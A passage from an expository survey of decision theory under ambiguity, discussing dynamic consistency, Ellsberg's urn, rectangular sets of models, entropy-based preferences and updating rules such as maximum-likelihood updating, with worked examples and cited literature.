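This position is appealing because the shape of a decision tree is often an accident, such as whether a report arrives before or after a deadline. An agent that cares only about results seems to be making a mistake if such accidents change the result it gets. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) builds a later version of the argument around regret that the agent could have foreseen. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond hoped to resolve much of the controversy over principles such as independence by working out what follows from the almost unquestioned idea that acts should be valued by their consequences.

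But Hammond's requirements go well beyond the unquestioned idea that plans should be valued only by what they yield. A worst-case planner accepts that idea, but it doesn't value what a plan yields in one case separately from what it yields in the others. To rule out such a planner, Hammond has to add that the rest of a decision tree should count as a fresh problem, that the tree's shape should never matter, and that all this should hold in every conceivable tree. His opponents each reject at least one of these additions.

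### Letting outcomes that did not happen count

In 1989 the economist Mark Machina rejected the idea that the rest of a decision tree should be treated as a fresh problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote his description of consequentialism as "snipping" the tree at the current choice and throwing the rest away. Machina was writing about risk, where the probabilities are known, and his best-known example is about a mother with one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son then points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, so she ought to toss again. The sensible answer is that he has had his chance, but if the mother snips the tree, she has to agree with him, and with the loser of every further toss.

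Machina argues that an agent who violates independence never valued the branches of a decision tree separately, so requiring it to ignore the branches that new information rules out imposes a separation it rejected at the start. Hanany and Klibanoff apply this argument to ambiguity and conclude that a dynamically consistent agent's updated preferences must depend on more than the event it has learned.

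In the urn example, the worst-case planner wanted the black bet because black and yellow hedge each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that once the agent knows the ball is not yellow, yellow can no longer hedge anything, so it should not affect the bet. The mother's choice is easier to defend than the planner's. Her son's lost chance makes the final allocation fair, and one could describe "his sister gets the treat after a fair toss" as a better outcome than "his sister gets the treat". It is harder to say how a missed payment for yellow makes a bet on black better.

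Siniscalchi answers Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection about sunk costs by arguing that the agent's bets do not depend on the cost. If the cost is zero and the two branches are considered separately, the agent still bets on black in the branch with the yellow payoff and on red in the branch without it. The cost only determines which branch the agent enters. The example shows that forgone payoffs matter to this agent, as Machina's followers say they should.

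Siniscalchi also has doubts about dropping consequentialism, and his own example is more damaging. In one version of it, the urn still holds 30 red balls among 90, but the agent also knows that at most 31 are black. If yellow pays 1, the black plan is worth $2/3$ and the red plan $59/90$, so the agent plans to bet on black. Once it hears "not yellow", it can keep to this plan by discarding every model that makes red more likely than black. That leaves models with 30 or 31 black balls, and a probability of black between 0.5 and about 0.508. If yellow pays nothing, the agent plans to bet on red and need not discard any models, so its probability of black ranges from 0 to about 0.508.

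The agent has received the same news about the same urn, yet it is nearly certain of the odds in one case and very unsure of them in the other. If ambiguity depends on the quality of the agent's information, as Ellsberg thought, a payment the agent can no longer receive should not affect how unsure it is. Siniscalchi adds that this problem does not arise for an agent with definite probabilities, which can let forgone outcomes affect its choices without changing its mind about what is likely. Machina's defence therefore works better for risk than for ambiguity. A resolute agent could keep its whole set of models and bet on black anyway, but it would be acting against its current assessment.

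### Planning around a change of mind

Siniscalchi prefers to drop dynamic consistency and have the agent use sophisticated planning. The agent's preferences still conflict over time, but he denies that this is a contradiction. In advance, the agent prefers being committed to betting on black, whereas its later preference for red is between two available bets. If these were the same preference, he argues, dynamic consistency would be a tautology instead of a substantive requirement.

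Al-Najjar and Weinstein propose a test for rationality taken from Gilboa and Schmeidler. A choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains what it involves, without giving them new information. For example, people often judge a combination of two events to be more likely than one of them alone, and are embarrassed when someone points out the mistake. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect people who make Ellsberg's choices to be just as embarrassed once they see the consequences of those choices.

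Siniscalchi accepts the test but wants it applied first, so that the agent reflects for as long as it likes before anyone studies its preferences. If its advance and later preferences still conflict, it has passed the test, and a critic who still objects to the conflict is only expressing his own preference. Siniscalchi requires at least that rankings be transitive and that the agent never choose something that does worse in every case. This rules out the naive planner, who pays the dealer for nothing, but not the sophisticated one.

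The main objection to the sophisticated planner is that it will pay to avoid free information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that a statistician who chose to ignore available data should feel embarrassed. Siniscalchi replies that the agent is paying for commitment, and he draws a comparison with risk. Someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2 need not like risk, because the gamble also has a much higher average payoff. Testing whether they like risk would require offering them a gamble and a certain payment with the same average. Similarly, refusing information that will also change one's later choices does not show a dislike of information.

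Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate the appeal to commitment and reject it. They argue that a set of models is a mental construct the agent made to help it think, so an agent that dislikes the results can change the set. They contrast this with a player in a game, who may commit to influence an opponent, and a smoker, who may throw away cigarettes because reasoning will not remove the craving. Siniscalchi replies that an agent that disliked the results would already have changed the set. He also sees no useful way to separate legitimate urges, which a person may guard against, from illegitimate ones, which the person must get rid of.

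This is a good reply if the agent's preferences are given and the economist's job is to describe them. It is less helpful to someone designing an artificial agent, who is still choosing the set of models and the updating rule.

### Applying the requirements to one order of news

The sure-thing principle follows only if both requirements hold for every event. An agent that knows the order in which it will receive information can apply the requirements only to the events it might learn. Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker took this approach in 1998, as did Epstein and Schneider in the 2003 published version of their paper.

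Suppose the announcer at the urn says only whether the ball is red. Take any plan that yields $r$ on red, $b$ on black and $y$ on yellow. Its worst-case value in advance is

$$\min_{0\le\lambda\le 2/3}\left[\tfrac13r+\lambda b+\left(\tfrac23-\lambda\right)y\right]=\tfrac13r+\tfrac23\min(b,y).$$

Once the planner learns "not red", black may have any probability from 0 to 1, so the rest of the plan is worth $\min(b,y)$. If two plans have the same payoff on red, it adds the same amount to both, so the planner ranks them the same way before and after the news. It never wants to change its plan, and it still makes both of Ellsberg's choices. Its preferences violate the sure-thing principle for the event "not yellow", but it never has to choose after learning only that event.

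Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that nothing is wrong with the announcement "not yellow", and that a theory of rational choice should specify what the agent does with whatever information it has. The usual answer is to fit the set of models to the order in which news arrives. Epstein and Schneider worked out which sets prevent reversals for a given order, and Savochkin and colleagues regard this as a practical solution for modelers. But the agent's set of models then depends partly on the timing of announcements as well as on its evidence about the urn.

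Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, presents three examples of where this leads as reasons to give up consequentialism once an agent has several models. The first uses Ellsberg's urn. If the agent will hear whether the ball is yellow, and is unsure about both black and yellow, a set that prevents reversals has to include a range of probabilities for red, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. It would therefore pay to exchange a ticket paying 100 dollars on red for a ticket with a known one-in-three chance of 100 dollars, although the two tickets are equally likely to win.

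Knox's second example involves drawing a ball twice from an urn of red and black balls, replacing it after the first draw. Whatever the urn contains, red then black should be exactly as likely as black then red, a property called exchangeability. But to prevent reversals, the set has to allow every combination of probabilities for the first draw with probabilities for the second. Suppose the probability of red can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 on the first draw, and also on the second, whichever color came first. One model in the set then gives red a probability of 0.6 on the first draw and 0.4 on the second, so red then black has probability $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, while black then red has probability $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. Knox shows that almost all the models in such a set violate exchangeability, so an agent that is sure the order doesn't matter still has to take seriously many models in which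 it does.

The third example turns this into a choice between investments. An asset has a high or low return in each of two periods. One bet wins if the returns are high then low, and the other wins if they are low then high. With the same ranges as before, each bet is worth $0.4\times0.4=0.16$ in the worst case. Now let the investor toss a fair coin to decide which bet to hold. If $p$ is the probability of a high return in the first period, the worst-case value is

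$$\min_{0.4\le p\le0.6}\left[\tfrac12\,p\times0.4+\tfrac12\,(1-p)\times0.4\right]=0.2.$$

The investor would therefore pay up to 0.04 to toss a coin between two bets it values equally. An investor who was sure that only the number of high returns mattered would see no point in the toss. Knox proves that an agent of this kind cannot be indifferent among the two bets and the coin toss if it is unsure about the first return and not completely certain of the second.

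Knox's own agent gives up consequentialism. Whenever it has to choose, it ranks its options as it would have at the beginning, using the full set of models. For a whole decision problem, this amounts to finding the least favourable model at the outset and updating it by Bayes' rule. In the urn problem where yellow pays 1, an agent that knew $\lambda$ could expect the larger of $2/3$ and $1-\lambda$. This is lowest when $\lambda$ is at least $1/3$, so the least favourable urn has at least 30 black balls, and black is a sound bet after "not yellow". If yellow pays nothing, the agent could expect the larger of $1/3$ and $\lambda$, which is lowest when the urn has at most 30 black balls, so it bets on red. The agent follows its plan in both problems, but the model it acts on depends on what yellow would have paid.

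His examples count only against consequentialists who also demand dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi's planner does not demand it, so it does not need to fit its set of models to the order in which news arrives. It can keep the probability of red at exactly $1/3$ and use only exchangeable models.

The worst-case rule itself may be to blame, but adopting a smoother rule does not by itself remove the conflict. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that many of their main arguments do not apply to several newer theories of ambiguity. He helped develop the smooth ambiguity model, in which the agent weights each of its models and averages their expected utilities, counting bad ones more heavily than good ones. Savochkin and colleagues study this model with one fixed piece of news, in problems where some uncertainty remains whichever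 way the news turns out. They find that both requirements hold if there is no ambiguity about the news itself, or none about what follows it. Otherwise both can hold only if the agent's aversion to ambiguity stays the same when all its payoffs rise by the same amount, and only if its beliefs also meet a further condition.

### Does reason demand consistency over time?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object more generally that a set of models is not really a set of beliefs. They argue that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and that choices based on the changed beliefs should match the agent's plan. No theory that allows Ellsberg's choices can satisfy both conditions. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, replies that economists formed their idea of belief by thinking about single probabilities, so they can hardly use it to settle whether single probabilities are enough.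 He also argues that if aversion to ambiguity is rational, the difficulties over time may be real, and people may have to get used to them.

Nehring nevertheless agrees that economists have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be a rational response to ambiguity. He thinks that a rational agent should look for choices it can defend under all its reasonable models, and he illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager. There are $m$ rival faiths, each with its own jealous god, and at most one of the gods exists. If one does, a secular life is worth $-10$, the right faith $9$ and a wrong faith $-11$. If none does, a secular life is worth 0 and any faith $-1$. Someone drawn to religion has no reason to favour one faith over another, so he considers picking at random. If some god exists, his expected utility is

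$$\frac{1}{m}\times9+\frac{m-1}{m}\times(-11)=-11+\frac{20}{m},$$

which is below $-10$ if there are more than 20 faiths. Picking at random is then worse than a secular life whether or not there is a god. Any other way of picking a faith would be just as arbitrary, so he chooses a secular life.

This reasoning depends on how many faiths are available, and Nehring concludes that defensible choices vary with the alternatives. Such choices therefore violate consistency conditions that economists often treat as a hallmark of rationality, even in decisions that involve no planning over time. If he is right, dynamic consistency can't be taken for granted either.

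Some philosophers go further and deny that rationality makes any demands across time. On the time-slice view, what an agent should believe or do at a given moment depends only on its situation at that moment, so it need not agree with its earlier self. Suppose that two friends, rather than one agent, dealt with the ticket dealer at the urn. The first pays to exchange a red ticket for a black one before the draw, then gives the black ticket to the second, who pays to exchange it for a red one after hearing "not yellow". The dealer has profited, but neither friend need have made a mistake. A time-slice theorist would judge a single agent at two times in the same way.

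Fischer (2025), in *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, applies a view of this kind to belief. Fischer defines an agent's present degrees of belief by its total evidence now, together with a fundamental set of prior probabilities that does not belong to any particular time. Philosophers usually take them to be the agent's earlier degrees of belief, updated on the latest evidence. On Fischer's account, seeing the first coin land gives the agent different total evidence, which supports a less precise opinion about the second coin, rather than spoiling the precise opinion it had before. Fischer argues that dilation then seems much less absurd.

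This helps less with plans than with beliefs. After "not yellow", the agent's total evidence about the urn still supports every probability of red from $1/3$ to 1, so a worst-case planner that conditions on this evidence and then takes the minimum still refuses the bet on black. The time-slice view doesn't require the planner to choose this way, however. Knox's agent can instead take its minimum over the whole problem, using the same fundamental set of models and the same total evidence, which includes what yellow would have paid. Both agents use only what is available to them when they choose.

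On the time-slice view, the naive planner does make a mistake when it plans, because it ignores its present evidence about what it will do later. An agent that uses this evidence plans as Siniscalchi recommends. It may be rational at every moment, but unless it can commit itself to the black plan, the most it can guarantee from betting on a colour is still $1/3$ instead of $2/3$.

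## Rectangular sets of models, which remove the reversals

If a worst-case planner's set of models suits the order in which news arrives, the planner can keep to its plans and still ignore branches that did not happen. Economists call such a set rectangular. Sarin and Wakker noticed in 1998 that rectangular sets prevent reversals in a two-stage problem, and Epstein and Schneider proved that, under certain assumptions, only rectangular sets do.

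### Mixing parts of different models

Suppose the agent will first learn which of the events $E_1,\dots,E_n$ has happened, and will learn everything else later. A model $p$ then consists of the probabilities of the news, $p(E_i)$, and the probabilities of what follows each piece of news, $p(\cdot\mid E_i)$. A set $C$ is rectangular if the agent can swap these parts between models without leaving the set. That is, for any models $p_0,p_1,\dots,p_n$ in $C$, the set also contains

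$$p_0(E_1)\,p_1(\cdot\mid E_1)+\dots+p_0(E_n)\,p_n(\cdot\mid E_n).$$

This combined model takes its probabilities for the news from $p_0$ and its probabilities for what follows $E_i$ from $p_i$.

The agent's set of models for the urn fails this test when the announcement is "yellow" or "not yellow". Each model gives a probability $y$ of yellow and a probability $q$ of red after "not yellow". An urn with no black balls has $y=2/3$ and $q=1$, and an urn with no yellow balls has $y=0$ and $q=1/3$. Combining the second urn's $y$ with the first urn's $q$ gives $y=0$ and $q=1$, which describes an urn with 90 red balls. The agent knows that only 30 balls are red, so its set does not include this model. On a graph of $q$ against $y$, the agent's models form a curve, and the smallest rectangular set that contains them is the whole rectangle around the curve.

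In a longer tree, each history has a set of next-step distributions, which are the probabilities that the models in $C$ give to whatever happens next. $C$ is rectangular if it contains every model that can be built by choosing one of these distributions at each history. Epstein and Schneider point out that rectangularity places no limit on the next-step distributions themselves. A designer can choose any range of them at each history, and the choices together determine exactly one rectangular set of models.

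Some problems naturally have rectangular sets. In one of their examples, a quantity moves up or down by 1 in each period, and the agent knows only that the probability of an upward move lies between $(1-\kappa)/2$ and $(1+\kappa)/2$. If the true probability can change freely within those limits from one period to the next, the agent should consider every combination of these probabilities, and its set is rectangular. If one unknown probability governs all the moves, the agent can learn about later moves from early ones, and the set is not rectangular. The urn's set is not rectangular either, because the same unknown number of black balls affects both the announcement and the bet.

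### Why rectangular sets prevent reversals

Epstein and Schneider's theorem concerns an agent that plans for the worst case at every history and considers only what can still happen. Its tastes stay the same, and it faces a fixed tree, so it knows in advance what it might learn and when. The theorem also assumes full support, meaning that every model gives positive probability to everything that can happen in the tree. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of models is rectangular and it updates the set prior by prior.

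The main step in the proof can be seen in two stages. Let $V(f)$ be the worst-case value of plan $f$ in advance, and $V_i(f)$ its worst-case value after $E_i$. By the law of total expectation,

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\sum_i p(E_i)\,EU_p(f\mid E_i).$$

If $C$ is rectangular, Nature can choose the probabilities of the news and the probabilities after each piece of news separately. Whatever probabilities it chooses for the news, it does most damage by making the plan's expected utility after each $E_i$ as low as possible. The minimum therefore splits into a minimum now and minima later:

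$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\sum_i p(E_i)\,V_i(f).$$

Suppose that $f$ is at least as good as $g$ after every possible piece of news, so that $V_i(f)\ge V_i(g)$ for all $i$. Then the sum for $f$ is at least as large as the sum for $g$ under every model. The same is true of their minimums, so $V(f)\ge V(g)$. If $f$ is strictly better after some $E_i$, it is also strictly better in advance, because full support gives $E_i$ positive probability under the worst model for $f$. So, as with a single model, the plan the agent judges best in advance still seems best later.

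The same formula lets the agent work backwards. It can find the best course after each piece of news, replace that part of the tree with its worst-case value, and repeat the calculation one step earlier. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* applies the same idea to control problems, and its November 2026 text shows that such a calculation works for all possible rewards only if the set is rectangular. In terms of Grünwald and Halpern's games, with a rectangular set Nature gains nothing by waiting for the news before it picks a model.

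To see why only rectangular sets remove the reversals, suppose that the agent is dynamically consistent and uses any closed and convex sets of models after the news. Take a plan $f$, and replace whatever it yields after each $E_i$ with a sure payoff of $V_i(f)$. The agent will be indifferent between the new plan and $f$ whatever it learns, so it must be indifferent between them in advance. The new plan's payoff depends only on the news, so its value is the right-hand side of the last formula.

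That expression is also the minimum over all combinations of $C$'s probabilities for the news with the agent's later models. The set of these combinations therefore gives every plan the same value as $C$ does. By Gilboa and Schmeidler's result, an agent's choices determine its closed and convex set of models uniquely, so the two sets are the same. $C$ therefore contains all the combinations, and the agent's later models are the results of applying Bayes' rule to each member of $C$. The theorem thus implies prior-by-prior updating, which Epstein and Schneider did not have to assume.

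### What happens to the urn

An agent whose set is not rectangular can add models until it is. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one is its rectangular hull. For the urn, the hull contains every model with

$$0\le y\le\tfrac23\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac13\le q\le1.$$

The probability of red is $(1-y)q$, which ranges from $1/9$ (when $y=2/3$ and $q=1/3$) to 1 (when $y=0$ and $q=1$). The agent knew that this probability was exactly $1/3$, but now has to plan for the whole range.

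The black plan pays on black or yellow, so it loses only if the ball is red. Its value is $1-(1-y)q$, which can now be as low as 0. The red plan's value is $y+(1-y)q$, which is $1/3$ at its lowest.

| | Original set, in advance | Hull, in advance | Either set, after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black plan | $2/3$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Red plan | $1/3$ | $1/3$ | $1/3$ |
| Coin toss | $1/2$ | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |

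With the hull, the agent ranks the plans the same way before and after the announcement. The set does not have full support, because some models in it assign yellow or black a probability of 0. But every model in it assigns "not yellow" a probability of at least $1/3$, which is enough for this choice.

If there is no coin, the agent with the hull plans to bet on red and does so, as a sophisticated agent with the original set would. But the sophisticated agent would pay to bind itself to the black plan, while the agent with the hull would pay nothing because it values that plan at 0. The hull makes the agent consistent by leading it to ignore the black plan's guarantee of $2/3$, which still holds because the urn hasn't changed.

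If the agent can toss a coin to choose its bet but is not bound by the result, the toss counts as another stage of the tree. The hull for this longer tree lets Nature choose a different $q$ after heads than after tails. Nature can then make the bet on black worth 0 if the coin selects black and the bet on red worth $1/3$ if it selects red, which lowers the value of the toss from $1/2$ to $1/6$. The agent now prefers to bet on red without tossing the coin.

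The hull also lowers the value of a bet on red to $1/9$, so in Knox's exchange of tickets the agent would give up as much as $2/9$ for the ticket with known odds. The agent still prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, but it now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", which reverses one of Ellsberg's choices. No rectangular set for this announcement can produce both of Ellsberg's choices, because together they violate the sure-thing principle for the event "not yellow".

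Epstein and Schneider reach the same result for their less ambiguous urn. They take the example to show that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency a problem in some settings, but do not conclude that the agent should use the hull. They recommend their theory for problems where step-by-step beliefs come naturally.

### A different hull for every order of news

The original set causes no reversals if the announcer says only whether the ball is red. Red has the same probability under every model, so the set is rectangular for that announcement. The hull for "yellow" or "not yellow" is not rectangular for the announcement about red.

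If the announcer says whether the ball is black, the agent needs a different hull. A model that gives red a probability of $1/9$, black $2/9$ and yellow $2/3$ belongs to the hull for the announcement about yellow, because it gives red a probability of $1/3$ once yellow is ruled out. After "not black", however, it gives red a probability of only $1/7$. No urn with 30 red balls out of 90 gives red less than $1/3$ after "not black", so this model is not in the hull for the announcement about black.

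The same issue arises in statistics, where the agent sees some data first and learns the true value of a parameter later, if at all. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes that a set can be rectangular for another order of information but not for this one, and that calling it "rectangular" without naming the order can be misleading.

*A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) shows by example that rectangular beliefs cannot guarantee dynamic consistency in games generally, because players may learn things in different orders. In the example, player 2 is dynamically consistent only if its beliefs about player 1 are rectangular. If player 3's beliefs about player 1 must agree with player 2's, they will suit the order in which player 2 learns things, which may not be the order in which player 3 learns them.

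### The case for using the hull anyway

The agent could instead make its set rectangular by removing models. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, show why this does not help with the urn. Suppose the agent keeps two models, in which the probability of black is $\lambda$ and $\mu$. Combining the first model's probabilities for the announcement with the second's for what follows gives red a probability of

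$$\left(\tfrac13+\lambda\right)\times\frac{1/3}{1/3+\mu}.$$

This equals $1/3$ only if $\lambda=\mu$. So the only rectangular subsets of the original set are single models, and an agent that picks one is no longer cautious about what it doesn't know.

Riedel and colleagues conclude that an agent may reasonably plan with models it knows to be false. They distinguish the agent's information from the set of models it uses to choose, and put two conditions on how the information determines that set. First, if the information consists of a single model, the agent must use that model. Second, if the next piece of news will determine the payoffs of two plans, the agent must rank one at least as high as the other whenever it is at least as good under every model the information allows. Together with dynamic consistency, these conditions require the agent to use a rectangular set inside the hull.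 The agent adds no models if its information is already rectangular, and after any piece of news it uses only models that its original information supports.

The agent need not use the whole hull. With the original urn, it could plan as though the probability of black lay between $1/6$ and $1/2$ and take the hull of that smaller set. Red would then have a probability between $1/5$ and $5/9$. The black plan would be worth $4/9$ and the red plan $1/2$. This is less pessimistic, but the agent would still bet on red.

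Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2022), in *Dynamically consistent objective and subjective rationality*, argue for the whole hull. They imagine a government with a panel of experts, each with a different model. If the experts all prefer one policy, the government chooses it. If they disagree, it follows the precautionary principle and judges each policy by the most pessimistic expert. The government can then choose a policy that it will regret whatever it learns next, and Bastianello and colleagues consider this a reason to revise the panel.

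Their remedy is to add imaginary experts. The enlarged panel must keep the original panel's unanimous rankings of policies whose results depend only on the coming news, and its unanimous rankings of any policies once the news is in. Neither kind of ranking causes reversals. The largest panel that meets these conditions is the hull. Adding fewer experts may not prevent reversals. In the urn where black has a probability between $1/6$ and $1/2$, suppose the agent adds only one expert, whose model gives red $1/5$, black $3/10$ and yellow $1/2$. The black plan is still worth $2/3$ in advance and the red plan $1/2$, but after "not yellow" the black plan is worth $1/3$ and the red plan $2/5$, so the agent's preference still reverses.

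Their own example shows how much using the hull can change a decision. A new virus may be very deadly, a false alarm or a known seasonal flu. The experts agree that the probability of a deadly virus is $1/3$, but their probabilities for a false alarm range from $1/90$ to $59/90$. A lockdown will be popular only if the virus is deadly, and staying open only if it is not. Every expert therefore gives the lockdown a one-in-three chance of being popular and staying open a two-in-three chance. The government will soon find out whether the virus is the flu. With the hull, the worst-case chance of popularity is about 0.116 for the lockdown and 0.043 for staying open, so the government locks down.

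Bastianello and colleagues present this as the more cautious choice, but the government overrules the unanimous original experts because of models that none of them holds. The government would not even have regretted staying open if the virus had turned out to be the flu.

The argument from regret is stronger when the agent would change its mind whatever it learned. Ceron and Vergopoulos describe an urn of 100 balls with equal numbers of red and yellow balls, and equal numbers of blue and pink ones. A bet pays 1 if the ball is blue or yellow. If red and yellow each have probability $r$, the bet wins with probability $(1/2-r)+r=1/2$, so the agent values it the same as a sure payment of $1/2$. The agent then learns that the ball is either "red or blue" or "yellow or pink". In both cases the bet's chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, so the agent strictly prefers the sure payment.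 In the hull, the proportion of red to blue can vary independently of the proportion of yellow to pink, which makes the bet worth 0 from the start.

Ceron and Vergopoulos derive the hull from two axioms that relate the agent's choices to its evidence. Under the consistency axiom, the agent must prefer one plan to another if it is better under every model the evidence allows, but only when the next piece of news will settle the uncertainty in both plans. Under the caution axiom, the agent prefers a plan whose payoff depends only on the news to a more ambiguous plan, unless there is some piece of news after which the ambiguous plan is better under every model. The first axiom keeps the agent's models inside the hull, and the second makes the agent use every model in the hull.

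They see this as an answer to critics who object that rectangularity restricts what evidence an agent may have. The evidence can take any form, they argue, and only the set used for choosing has to be rectangular. They accept that someone may still reject the axioms, but consider it progress that the debate is now about those. For the three-colour urn, the consistency axiom does seem hard to accept, because it allows the agent to disregard the fact that "black or yellow" wins two times in three under every model its evidence permits.

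### A limit on relative entropy, or a price for it

Relative entropy, which Hansen and Sargent use to limit how far a model $q$ may be from their reference model $p$, is

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_s q(s)\ln\frac{q(s)}{p(s)},$$

which is 0 if the two models agree. The set of all models within a fixed limit, often called an entropy ball, is not rectangular. In two stages, relative entropy is the sum of a part for the news and a part for what follows:

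$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q(E_i)\ln\frac{q(E_i)}{p(E_i)}+\sum_i q(E_i)\,D\big(q(\cdot\mid E_i)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid E_i)\big).$$

Under a fixed limit on total distortion, the more Nature distorts the news, the less it can distort what comes later.

Suppose the reference model is a series of independent fair coin tosses and the limit on relative entropy is 0.2. Raising the probability of heads to 0.8 on one toss gives a relative entropy of about 0.193, so the set includes a model that changes only the first toss and another that changes only the second. Changing both gives about 0.385, which is over the limit. A rectangular set containing the first two models would have to include the model that changes both tosses.

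Epstein and Schneider suggest that the agent could treat the ball as a description of what is possible and use its hull to choose. But the hull of an entropy ball can be very large. In the coin example, a model may leave the first two tosses fair and make the third almost certain to land heads if the first two did. Two heads in a row have a probability of only $1/4$, so the model's relative entropy is at most $\tfrac14\ln2\approx0.173$, which is within the limit. Other models within the limit make the third toss almost certain to land tails, or do either of these after a different result of the first two tosses. The hull combines all these models, so from the third toss onwards it allows almost any probability of heads. Epstein and Schneider also suggest that the designer could set a separate limit on relative entropy at each step and build the rectangular set from those limits, which avoids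 this problem.

Hansen and Sargent keep the ball but use a different updating rule. By Epstein and Schneider's account, the agent first finds the best plan and the worst model for that plan. At each later point, it keeps only the updated models that are no further from the reference model, from that point on, than this worst model is. The agent then carries out its best plan, although it may still change how it ranks other plans.

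Epstein and Schneider object that the agent's choices now depend on branches that did not happen. They compare two consumers who have the same tastes, reference model and current wealth, and who face the same prices from now on. Their situations differ only in what they had at the start and in a price that would have applied if something else had happened. The two consumers make different choices because the worst model for the original plan depended on that price. Epstein and Schneider grant that this may not matter to someone who only wants to explain why an agent follows one particular plan, but they add that assuming an ordinary agent with a single model, the worst one, would then explain the plan just as well.

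The difficulty goes away if the agent puts a price on relative entropy instead of a limit. It then scores a plan by

$$V(f)=\min_q\big\{EU_q(f)+\theta\,D(q\,\|\,p)\big\},$$

where a larger $\theta$ makes it more expensive for Nature to depart from the reference model. Economists call these multiplier preferences, and they also come from Hansen and Sargent. A price does not run out as a budget does, so what Nature spends on the news has no effect on what it can do later. Since relative entropy is a sum over the stages, the minimum splits:

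$$V(f)=\min_q\Big\{\sum_i q(E_i)\,V_i(f)+\theta\sum_i q(E_i)\ln\frac{q(E_i)}{p(E_i)}\Big\}.$$

The agent can again work backwards, and it is dynamically consistent without taking account of branches that did not happen.

The urn shows what this costs. Solving the minimisation gives

$$V(f)=-\theta\ln\sum_s p(s)\,e^{-u(f(s))/\theta},$$

so the agent ranks plans just as an agent with the single model $p$ and the utility function $-e^{-u/\theta}$ would. Suppose the reference model gives each colour a probability of $1/3$, and $\theta=1$. The black plan and the red plan are then both worth about 0.547 in advance, and the two bets are both worth about 0.380 after "not yellow". The agent has no reason to change its mind, but it also makes no distinction between the known probability of red and the guessed probability of black. It cannot make both of Ellsberg's choices, whatever reference model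 it has.

### Rectangularity for other rules

Rectangular sets and multiplier preferences have something in common, which Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, express as a general condition. Let $I_0$ be the rule that values whole plans in advance, $I_{+1}$ the rule that values payoffs depending only on the next piece of news, and $I_i$ the rule that values the rest of a plan after $E_i$. Leaving out discounting, the condition is

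$$I_0(f)=I_{+1}\big(I_1(f),\dots,I_n(f)\big).$$

In other words, the plan must be worth as much in advance as a simpler one that pays, after each piece of news, whatever the rest of the original plan would be worth then. This condition is the law of iterated expectations when all the rules are ordinary expectations, and rectangularity when they take minimums over sets of models. The black plan fails it with the original set for the urn, because the plan is worth $2/3$ in advance but 0 when the agent works backwards.

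Marinacci and colleagues call the condition generalized rectangularity and use it to find which rules are compatible with planning backwards. They consider agents that are dynamically consistent, ignore the past, and prefer one plan to another if it gives higher discounted utility in every case. For such an agent, adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of a plan must raise the plan's value by exactly that amount, so the agent's aversion to ambiguity cannot depend on how well off it is. Savochkin and colleagues found a similar restriction for the smooth ambiguity model.

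If the agent also likes to hedge, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion requires, it must have what economists call variational preferences. It scores a plan by

$$\min_q\big\{EU_q(f)+c(q)\big\},$$

where $c(q)$ is the price Nature pays for using model $q$. A worst-case planner charges nothing for models in its set and an infinite price for all others, while multiplier preferences charge $\theta D(q\,\|\,p)$. A designer who wants an agent of this kind can choose the prices, but they too must fit together from one stage to the next.

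## Updating rules that preserve the original plan

An agent can also keep its set of models but change how it updates them. Discarding some models instead of updating them all leaves fewer worst cases to guard against, and an agent that discards the right ones will still want to carry out its plan. Kovach (2015) notes in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* that the best-known rules all leave the agent with the same beliefs when the set is rectangular. The rules lead to different beliefs for non-rectangular sets like the urn's.

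### Discarding models that predicted the news badly

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed maximum-likelihood updating in 1993. The agent keeps only the models under which the news was most probable and applies Bayes' rule to those. In the urn example, "not yellow" has probability $1/3+\lambda$, which is highest when $\lambda=2/3$. The agent therefore concludes that the urn holds no yellow balls. A bet on black is now worth $2/3$ and a bet on red $1/3$.

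Maximum-likelihood updating always leads the agent to prefer black after it learns "not yellow". This matches its plan if yellow pays 1, but if yellow pays nothing, it had planned to bet on red. The agent therefore breaks its plan when the payment for yellow is below $1/2$, whereas with prior-by-prior updating it does so when the payment is above $1/2$. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's argument implies that any rule that ignores the payment for yellow must break the plan either below $1/2$ or above it.

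Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, shows how much consistency each rule keeps. Suppose that after the news the agent is indifferent between a bet and a sure payment of $v$. Under prior-by-prior updating, it is also indifferent in advance if both options pay $v$ when the news does not arrive. Under maximum-likelihood updating, it is indifferent in advance if both pay something very good in that case. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpreted this as pessimism, since the agent judges its options as though it had just missed the best possible prize. Cheng adds that for some sets of models even the best prize is not good enough, because the amount needed varies from bet to bet.

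One can defend discarding models as a form of learning. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, imagines someone who at first considers all three colours in the urn equally likely. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, she may infer that the urn holds more black balls than yellow ones, and should then prefer black to red. Dynamic consistency would require her to remain indifferent between the two.

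Discarding models also helps the agent in Siniscalchi's example, which bet against a signal it considered 98 per cent reliable. It did so because of a model under which the observed signal had a probability of only 0.01. Maximum-likelihood updating discards that model, so the agent follows the signal.
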